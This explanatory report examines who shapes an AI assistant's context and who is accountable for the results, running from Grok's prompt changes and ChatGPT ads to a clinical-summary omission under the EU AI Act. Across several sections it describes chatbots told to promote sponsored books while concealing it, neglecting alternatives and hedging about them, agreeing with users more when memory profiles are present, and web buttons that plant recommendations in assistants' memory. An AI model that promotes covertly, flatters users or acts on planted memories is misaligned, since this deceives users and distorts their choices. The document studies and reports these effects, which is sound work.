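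xAI explained the change nearly two days after it happened. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from altering them without review.

Nobody measured whether Grok's posts changed anyone's mind. They may have persuaded very few people, because Grok clumsily raised South Africa where it didn't belong and users noticed. If the instruction had worked only when someone asked about South Africa, most people would have seen nothing odd.

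Publishing prompts makes such changes easier to find, but only if the published version is complete and current. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, Willison found that a sentence xAI blamed for the posts was missing from the history of the company's published prompts.

### Advertising beside the answer

Providers also have a commercial reason to influence what users see. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. By the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers.

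Under the rules in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI labels each ad as sponsored, places it apart from the response, and promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier reactions to ads. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but not users' conversations. Users can see why they got an ad, delete their ad data and turn off personalisation.

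These rules would prevent the review trick in ChatGPT's own answers if OpenAI keeps to them, but users can't directly check whether it does. OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but people can keep trusting an assistant even if its answers stop being independent.

The rules can also change. The February test kept ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August OpenAI allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March. In September the company began testing Sponsored Agents, which let users who click an ad start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). Users know a business is behind the agent, but they don't know which facts the business gave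 it or left out.

Other companies set different limits on advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares their published policies. Google can place ads above or below its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, and in some markets inside them. Anthropic keeps ads out of Claude and doesn't let advertisers pay to influence its answers.

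### Advertising inside the context

Those policies cover ads that a company shows to a person. An ad can also reach the model first, in a tool's result. For example, a shopping tool might return ten products with a paid one at the top. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for such ads among public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for assistants to call outside tools.

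The researchers found evidence of advertising on only 579 of 101,363 open servers, or 0.57%. That is a minimum, because they could not test servers that require a login. They then examined 6,499 ads for five kinds of disclosure, including a sponsored label, the advertiser's name and the reason for showing the ad. Only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% had none of the five. About 65% of the links hid their destination.

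The tools adapted their ads to the request. When the researchers kept the subject the same but changed the purpose, for instance from asking a general question to wanting to buy something, the ads changed substantially, but each tool's disclosures did not.

American and European advertising rules assume that a person sees the ad next to its label. The US Federal Trade Commission requires clear and conspicuous disclosure, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires an ad to show that it is an ad, who is behind it and why the user is seeing it. But in a tool result, the label is just more text in the context window, and the model may leave it out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues did not test how often this happens. They propose that tools mark each paid item in a standard field, which the assistant's software could show to the user whatever the model writes.

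Operators of these tools have a reason not to label their ads. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, labelling an item as sponsored made agents less likely to choose it. An operator who labels ads may therefore lose sales to one who doesn't, which is a good argument for requiring all operators to label them.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

A false or slanted memory can affect many tasks, while an ad in a tool result affects only one. In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to plant recommendations in the memory of users' assistants. Websites offered a button that promised an AI summary of the page, but clicking it also sent the visitor's assistant a request to remember the company as a trusted source, often for future conversations.

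Over 60 days, the researchers found about 50 different requests of this kind from 31 real businesses, in fields including health, finance and legal services. One of the businesses sold security products. Some requests contained whole passages of marketing copy.

Microsoft gives the imaginary example of a finance chief who clicks such a button and forgets about it. Weeks later, the finance chief's assistant strongly recommends a cloud supplier. The researchers counted attempts, not successes, and report that results varied between assistants and over time. Some attempts that had worked on Microsoft's Copilot no longer did. So the report shows that ordinary companies are willing to try this, but not that they have changed many recommendations.

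If a planted memory is saved, the user may have trouble recognising it as planted. Microsoft advises people to delete memories they don't remember creating, but when researchers could still count ChatGPT's memories, it had saved most of them without being asked, so unfamiliar entries were normal. "Trusts this health site" would look much like any other preference the system had saved. Unlike an ad, a memory also has authority because it seems to be something the user wanted.

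### Credit for a well-organised page

A third party can gain prominence through the way it presents its material, without planting anything. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested this with an agent based on GPT-5.4 that searched the web to answer everyday questions. They picked 113 pairs of documents that appeared to support the same fact, and a human reviewer later confirmed 103 of the pairs. For one document in each pair, they prepared two versions with the same facts and nearly the same length, one in continuous prose and the other with headings, short paragraphs and lists or a table. They then replayed the agent's last step with each version, keeping the rest of the context fixed.

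The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer than the prose version, which averaged about 2.7. The answers did not contain more citations overall, and the other document in the pair kept its share, so the extra citations would probably otherwise have gone to other sources. The effect on whether the document was cited at all was 4.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

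A reader who sees one source cited four times may take it for the main evidence, even if it was cited more often only because its headings were clearer. This distortion is modest and usually innocent, since clear headings also help human readers. The experiment measured visible credit, not influence, so it doesn't show that better formatting changes what an assistant concludes. It also offers little help to anyone hoping to exploit the effect, because the direction of the effect varied between tests when the same words were put into a plain list.

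The order of search results affected the agent's citations less than the raw citation rates suggest. The agent cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared at the top of a search and 42.8% of those that first appeared fifth, but search engines put better pages first. When Selvam and Ghosh moved the same document above its rival, its chance of being cited rose by 7.9 percentage points in the main test, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and did not rise in a second set of pairs. Studies that only observe which sources get cited could therefore exaggerate the power of whoever controls the ranking.

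### Slanted assistants and what people choose

The best recent evidence on whether people follow a slanted assistant comes from a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, and others a chatbot built on one of five leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

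| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote them and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

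Random choice would have produced a rate of about 20%. Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but a hidden instruction to promote them led to nearly three times the rate seen with the search engine. The five models did not differ significantly.

The chatbots did this partly by neglecting the unsponsored books. They wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they added more caveats to the unsponsored ones. Users chose a sponsored book more often in conversations with more of this neglect and hedging, but this doesn't prove that the neglect caused the choice, because the tactics in each conversation were left to the models. The chatbots also praised and embellished, but they rarely made things up.

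People using the neutral chatbot could still see every book the search returned, with its original description. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of removing the alternatives altogether, as the system does in the review example.

The stakes were low, since the books cost less than $10. The researchers also asked participants not to look for information elsewhere, whereas someone buying a car would probably read other reviews. Yet people didn't seem to regret their choices much. Those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as willing as the others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar, and the share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points after they learned about the sponsorship.

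Biased models can shift people's political opinions. *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 299 Democrats and Republicans talked with a liberal, conservative or neutral model about unfamiliar policies and about how to divide a city's budget. Participants who talked with a biased model moved towards its slant, even when it ran against their own party. Those who knew more about AI seemed to move somewhat less. The effect would probably be weaker on issues where people already have settled views, such as abortion.

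### What a label can and cannot do

In the book experiment, labels and an explicit warning lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that this kind of disclosure is not enough. Labels could still have an effect, since a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a range from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about one. The comparison is also between two rounds of the study, run a few weeks apart, which makes it less reliable than a comparison within one round.

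Still, the instruction to promote had raised sponsored choices by 34 points over the neutral chatbot, so even a 12-point reduction would leave about two-thirds of that increase.

The low score for identifying promoted books also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers first asked people whether they had noticed any bias and gave a zero to everyone who answered no. A person who saw every label but answered no because they thought labelled promotion was fair would have scored zero.

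A "Sponsored" label may do so little because it shows that someone has an interest in the selection, but not how that interest affected it. In the review example, a reader who sees "sponsored" above three positive reviews can't work out how much to lower their confidence. "We show three positive reviews whenever we have them" would lower a careful reader's confidence from 84% to 55%, and "3 of 10 reviews are positive" would lower it to 4%. Real readers won't do the arithmetic, but most people can see that three out of ten is bad. The book experiment did not test disclosures of this kind.

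### An assistant that has learned the user's views

The user can also be the one who does the selecting. Someone who already likes a phone might ask an assistant for reviews that explain why people love it. The assistant finds three, which puts the user in the same position as the dishonest shop's customer. The user asked for only positive reviews and so could correct for the bias, but an hour later they may remember only that the assistant recommended the phone.

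Memory can have this effect without any such request, because a model may tend to agree with what it knows about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) examined sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. The study compared models' responses with and without context from two weeks of real conversations collected from 38 people. Models generally became more agreeable with the context. The increases were largest when the context was a memory profile of the user, such as 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

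Some models became more agreeable even when the added conversations were artificial and unrelated to the user. Llama 4 Scout, for example, became 15% more agreeable. Length or a friendly tone may therefore explain part of the effect. But the models reflected a user's political or personal outlook more closely only when they could correctly infer it from the conversations. Both models date from 2025, and companies have worked on agreeableness since, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

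Context can mislead people even when nobody intends it to. Suppose a user complains to an assistant about a colleague in March, then asks in June whether the colleague's email is rude. If the complaint is still in the assistant's context, the assistant may say yes partly because of it. The user will probably take the answer as a second opinion, even though it partly reflects their own.

### Is user control the remedy?

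Giving users control over the context would limit some of these powers. Users who can read and delete memories can remove a planted recommendation. If they can switch off ad personalisation, they can stop their past chats from shaping the ads they see, and if they can choose the sources for a question, they depend less on a company's ranking.

The same controls make it easier for users to build a context that supports what they already believe. If a user switches off every source that annoys them, the assistant's answers will come to resemble their opinions and make those opinions look better supported than before. The user may trust these answers more than answers based on a stranger's selection, because they chose the sources themselves. No experiment described here measures how often people do this. Some would surely use the controls to add opposing views, but a tool that only prompts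 people to choose what to keep gives them no reason to do so.

A user can easily test whether saved memories are affecting a recommendation by asking the same question in a temporary chat that has no access to them, without hinting at the answer they hope for. If the recommendation changes, something in memory may have caused it. One comparison isn't conclusive, because answers also vary by chance. When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated answers from an identical context, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a document changed.

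This check can't detect an instruction in the system prompt, because the provider sends the prompt with both chats. It also can't detect an unlabeled paid item that a tool returns both times. A user can delete only what they can find, and most people will never read a system prompt even if the company publishes it. But it may be enough for a few people to read it. In February 2025, a few people read Grok's instructions and complained about a line in them, and xAI then removed it for everyone.

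## Who is answerable when person and system chose the context together?

xAI could blame an employee for changing Grok's instructions, but many bad results have no single culprit. Suppose a hospital assistant summarises a patient's record when the patient goes home, leaves out an allergy to penicillin, and a clinician signs the summary. The family doctor relies on it and prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. The clinician approved the document, but software had selected the notes that the model read, and the model's summary determined what the clinician saw of them.

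*How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam and Choi, 2026) defines *accountability* as identifiable people or organisations having to explain and justify what a system does, and being open to consequences for it. More than one of them can be accountable for the same mistake. The clinician may have to explain the signature, the hospital may have to explain how much time it gave staff for checking, and the supplier may have to explain why its software left out the allergy.

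### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate automated systems can similarly end up absorbing blame. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another reading, which misled them into thinking there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. Newspapers blamed human error.

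Like these operators, the clinician acted on incomplete information from the system. The clinician could have opened the patient's full record, while the operators had no better gauge to look at. But the operators had alarms warning them that something was wrong, and nothing about a fluent summary would alert the clinician.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. Press reports blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault unless patients reported pain, and that investigators had spent months studying the causes before the accidents became public. By contrast, after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably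 not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's automatic braking.

Elish chose these accidents to illustrate the idea, so we can't use them to estimate how often blame is misplaced. The paper also concerns public blame, not legal liability. Still, the accidents suggest that a clinician is more likely to become a crumple zone when nobody can quickly establish what happened inside the system. The clinician's signature is on the document from the first day, but finding out why the software skipped a letter may take months, if anyone can do it.

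### The duty of the person who signs

Many professions take the opposite view, that whoever signs is responsible and should have checked. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles, and courts have consistently upheld this. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since a machine can't answer to society. Patients also need someone who can explain their treatment, and signers would have little reason to read a document if signing it carried no duty.

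Courts have applied this view to lawyers who use AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, one lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the court filing based on it without reading the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. In 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the other side questioned them. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

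That outcome seems fair because the signer could easily have looked up the cases and found that they didn't exist. If ChatGPT had instead cited only real cases and left out the one that defeated the client's argument, looking up every citation would not have revealed the omission. The signer would have had to do a fresh search.

The clinician's duty also depends on how much work a check involves. Suppose a full record takes 20 minutes to read, a summary takes two, and the clinician sends 12 patients home in a day. Reading every record would take four hours, and the summaries would save no time. Opening each patient's allergy list might take 20 seconds, or four minutes for all 12. A hospital can reasonably expect clinicians to check the list, but not to find a reaction that appears once, in a scanned letter from another hospital, among hundreds of pages.

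### How 15 researchers kept responsibility

Gautam and Choi observed people who would have to answer for work they had partly delegated. They asked 15 researchers, 11 of them doctoral students, to think aloud as they explored scientific literature with AI tools. The researchers used a tool they chose themselves, then Research Rabbit, which finds papers through citation links, and Elicit, which searches for papers and summarises them.

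Nine of the 15 worried that they couldn't see where the tools got their material or how the tools selected it. One didn't understand the logic a tool used to add papers after a search. Another didn't know how many databases a tool covered, so couldn't have reported the sources of a study with certainty.

They dealt with this partly by limiting what they delegated. Ten used AI for organising and other supporting tasks, and nine insisted on making the central scholarly judgements themselves. All 15 also relied on signs of credibility, such as a familiar author or a high citation count. Eight checked names, dates and citations by hand, sometimes repeatedly.

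Most of these checks can catch a bad paper the tool returned, but not a good one it missed. Recognising an author's name may even make omissions worse, because it favours established researchers over newcomers. Leaving the final judgement to the researcher doesn't fully solve the problem either, because researchers can judge only the papers they see.

The study didn't measure how many errors these habits caught, and thinking aloud may have made people more careful than usual. Most of the doctoral students were far into their studies and had learned to do research before AI tools became common. One participant, an associate professor, thought students would not know whether information applied to their question. Junior clinicians may have the same difficulty and less time to check.

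### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring, education and credit, as well as AI in certain regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for these systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices, according to the National Law Review. The amendments did not reword Articles 12, 13, 14 or 26, but as of December 2026 none of the four applies.

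| Provision | What it requires | Does it require a record of the context? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically | Not in general |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Providers must give deployers instructions that cover the system's abilities, limits and, where relevant, its logs | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to understand, monitor and override the system | No |
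| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers must assign competent overseers and keep the logs they control for at least six months | Only if the system logs the context |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisations must give people a copy of the personal data they hold about them | Only if the organisation has kept it |

The Act's definition of "input data" is broad enough to include the notes that a hospital assistant retrieves. But *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explicitly requires a log of input data only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and even then only of the input that led to a match. That log could help someone who was wrongly identified, but it would not necessarily help investigators learn why the system missed a suspect.

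For other systems, the log has to cover events that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. A regulator could argue that choosing which notes to summarise is such an event. *Harmonised standards*, the technical documents companies can follow to show they comply, might settle the question, but they are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out.

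*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reads the article more strictly. It argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do or check what. This makes sense for the hospital, where a complete software log would still not show whether the clinician had seen a warning. No court has tested this reading, since the article doesn't apply yet.

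The European Commission's *Article 14* comes closer to the clinician's difficulty. It says overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect unexpected performance and remain aware of automation bias. A clinician could hardly detect an omission if the interface doesn't show what the software left out, so the article may support a duty to show exclusions, though it doesn't name one. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Warning a clinician not to rely too much on summaries doesn't help them decide which summary to doubt.

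According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, deployers must ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative only "to the extent" that they control it. The duty to keep logs has the same limit, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. A hospital that uses a supplier's online service may control neither the input data nor the logs. Providers must also keep logs under Article 19, and the amended Article 25 requires them to agree in writing with their suppliers on the information and technical access they need. The hospital would still be wise to secure access to the logs in its contract. The privacy association IAPP, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, warns that mid-sized companies often can't prove that anyone knows how to retrieve the relevant logs.

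These articles might also not apply to the hospital assistant at all. Whether a program that summarises records counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. If it is a high-risk device, the Commission can still limit Articles 12 to 14 where product law gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. A system on the market before August 2028 has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

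The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already applies, and the amendments leave it in place. Under Article 15, the patient can ask the hospital for their data, the purposes it is used for and, if the hospital got it from someone else, any available information about its source. If the hospital has stored the text that the model received, the request should cover the patient's data in it. But Article 15 doesn't oblige a hospital to create or keep that text, and other parts of the GDPR require organisations to keep no more personal data than they need. The right also belongs to the patient, so a clinician accused of carelessness can't use it to obtain the patient's data.

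### What a reviewer would need

A *context record* is a stored account of what entered the context window, how it got there and what the person saw. A reviewer would need at least the following to reconstruct the clinician's decision.

| What the record contains | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The exact text sent to the model, in order, including hidden instructions | What did the model read? |
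| The person, rule or model that selected each item | Who has to explain the selection? |
| Available items that the software left out, and the rule or limit that excluded them | Could the system have found the allergy? |
| Every summary of earlier text, with the original | Did shortening remove the allergy? |
| Versions of the model, system prompt, search software, settings and patient record | What has changed since then? |
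| The output, the screen the person saw, the sources they opened, their edits and their approval | What could the person have known when signing? |

*Record keeping*, a practical guide to the AI Act, recommends logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and users' changes. That would cover much of the first and last rows, but a list of inputs wouldn't show what the software excluded. The second row follows a recommendation from MemoSync's developers.

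The hospital couldn't compile all of this alone, because the company that runs the model may add text to a request after receiving it, as Anthropic did with its token counts. So the company has to record the final input or send it back to the hospital.

The record has to include the original output because running the same input again may produce a different summary. Repeated runs can still help find a cause. If the letter about the allergy was missing from the context, a reviewer could add it and generate 20 new summaries. If 19 of them mentioned the allergy, the search's failure to find the letter probably caused the omission. If only three did, the model might well have omitted the allergy even if the search had found the letter.

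### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

Text takes up little space. A context of 30,000 tokens is about 120,000 characters, or 0.12 megabytes. A hospital that made 1,000 summaries a day, using one such call for each, would accumulate about 22 gigabytes in six months, which fits on a phone. Agents that call a model dozens of times need more storage, but software can store each new piece of text once and record which calls included it.

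Privacy is a more serious objection. A context record creates a second copy of a patient's most sensitive information, which someone could steal or misuse. It also shows what staff looked at and for how long, which a manager could use to monitor them. Two of the researchers in Gautam and Choi's study had similar worries about AI companies. One feared that a company would train on their prompts and so leak an unpublished research question.

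A hospital can avoid much of the copying by storing references to documents instead of their text. Each reference would include a *hash*, a short code computed from the document that changes if anyone alters it. A reviewer could then fetch the letter and confirm that it was the same one. This works only if the hospital keeps old versions, because a hash can show that a letter has changed but can't recover the wording of one that was corrected or deleted.

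The hospital also has to decide how long to keep the record. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but an allergy missing from a summary may do no harm until the patient next needs an antibiotic, perhaps years later. Keeping the record as long as the summary would solve this but prolong the privacy risk. As a compromise, the hospital could keep detailed data about staff behaviour briefly and the list of selected and excluded documents for longer.

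Suppliers may object that a record would expose their system prompts and ranking rules. That concern is better met by restricting who can read the record than by not keeping one. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar conflict in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a person wanted to know how a company had assessed their credit. The court held that a company claiming trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court handling the case, which then decides how much the person may see. An independent reviewer could examine a context record in the same way.

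The European Union gave its AI Office new powers to demand access to AI systems and order companies to retain data. These powers cover only AI that is part of very large online platforms and search engines, and systems whose provider also made the underlying model, with exceptions that include medical devices. Neither power can recover a context that the software has already discarded.

### The missing allergy

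Recent studies suggest that omissions like the one in the hospital example are a realistic concern. In *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams et al., 2025), doctors rated summaries for 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or a model had written them. They rated the two kinds about equally overall, but the model's summaries were less comprehensive and averaged 2.91 errors each, compared with 1.82 in the physicians'. A summary with more errors can therefore seem just as good.

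*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari and colleagues, 2025) examined 450 notes that models had written from consultation transcripts. Clinicians found 84 sentences with serious inventions and 286 serious omissions, or nearly two such omissions for every three notes. Errors counted as serious if they could affect diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. The researchers were testing 18 set-ups, some much worse than others, and they reduced the errors by improving the instructions. Newer models probably omit less. Neither study tested how many omissions a busy clinician would catch before signing.

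If a patient is harmed, the first step is to find where the allergy disappeared.

| What happened | What the record would show | Who has to explain it first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had written the allergy down | No available document mentions it | The staff who took the patient's history |
| The search missed the letter | The letter is among the excluded items | The supplier, or the hospital if it set the limits |
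| Software shortened the letter | The original mentions the allergy, but the shortened version doesn't | The supplier |
| The model read about the allergy and left it out | The allergy is in the input but not in the output | The supplier and the maker of the model |
| The clinician deleted it | The allergy is in the output but not in the signed version | The clinician |

Without a record, all five cases look the same: a clinician has signed a summary that doesn't mention the allergy. The clinician's share of the responsibility also depends on how the assistant divides the selection between itself and the clinician. The judgements below are moral, and courts applying national negligence law might reach different results.

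Suppose first that the system doesn't report what it leaves out. The clinician gets a well-written page with no sign that the software skipped 19 of the patient's 61 documents, including the letter about the allergy. The supplier has the most to answer for, because it designed the system to select documents without disclosing which ones it skipped. The hospital has to explain whether it tested the assistant for omissions before relying on it. If the allergy was also on the standard list, the clinician should have checked there. If it was only in the letter, blaming the clinician would make them a moral crumple zone.

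In a second design, the system displays a line above the summary saying that the assistant did not read 19 documents, including "Allergy clinic, 2019". A clinician who ignores that line and signs is much more answerable, because the warning was specific and the letter would have taken a minute to read. The supplier still has to explain why its software ranked an allergy letter so low.

But showing exclusions can also shift blame unfairly. If the line led to a list of 300 files with names like "Scan 0047", the supplier could later point out that the clinician had received full disclosure, even though nobody could have checked the list in time. A disclosure should transfer responsibility only if a competent person could have acted on it. An exclusion list would not help if the model had read the letter and left the allergy out.

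In the third design, the clinician selects the documents. Leaving out a clearly labelled allergy letter would be the clinician's mistake. If the clinician included the letter and the model ignored the allergy, the supplier would again have to explain the omission, though the clinician, having chosen the letter, would have had a better chance of noticing it. The hospital would still be responsible for allowing enough time, since choosing among 61 documents could take almost as long as reading the important ones.

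Even in this design, the clinician chooses only from what the software displays. A search may have put the allergy letter on the fourth page of results, or failed to list it because the scan was unreadable. The log would show 42 documents the clinician picked by hand, which looks like full control. A reviewer couldn't tell whether the clinician rejected the letter or never had the chance to choose it unless the log also included the list on the screen.
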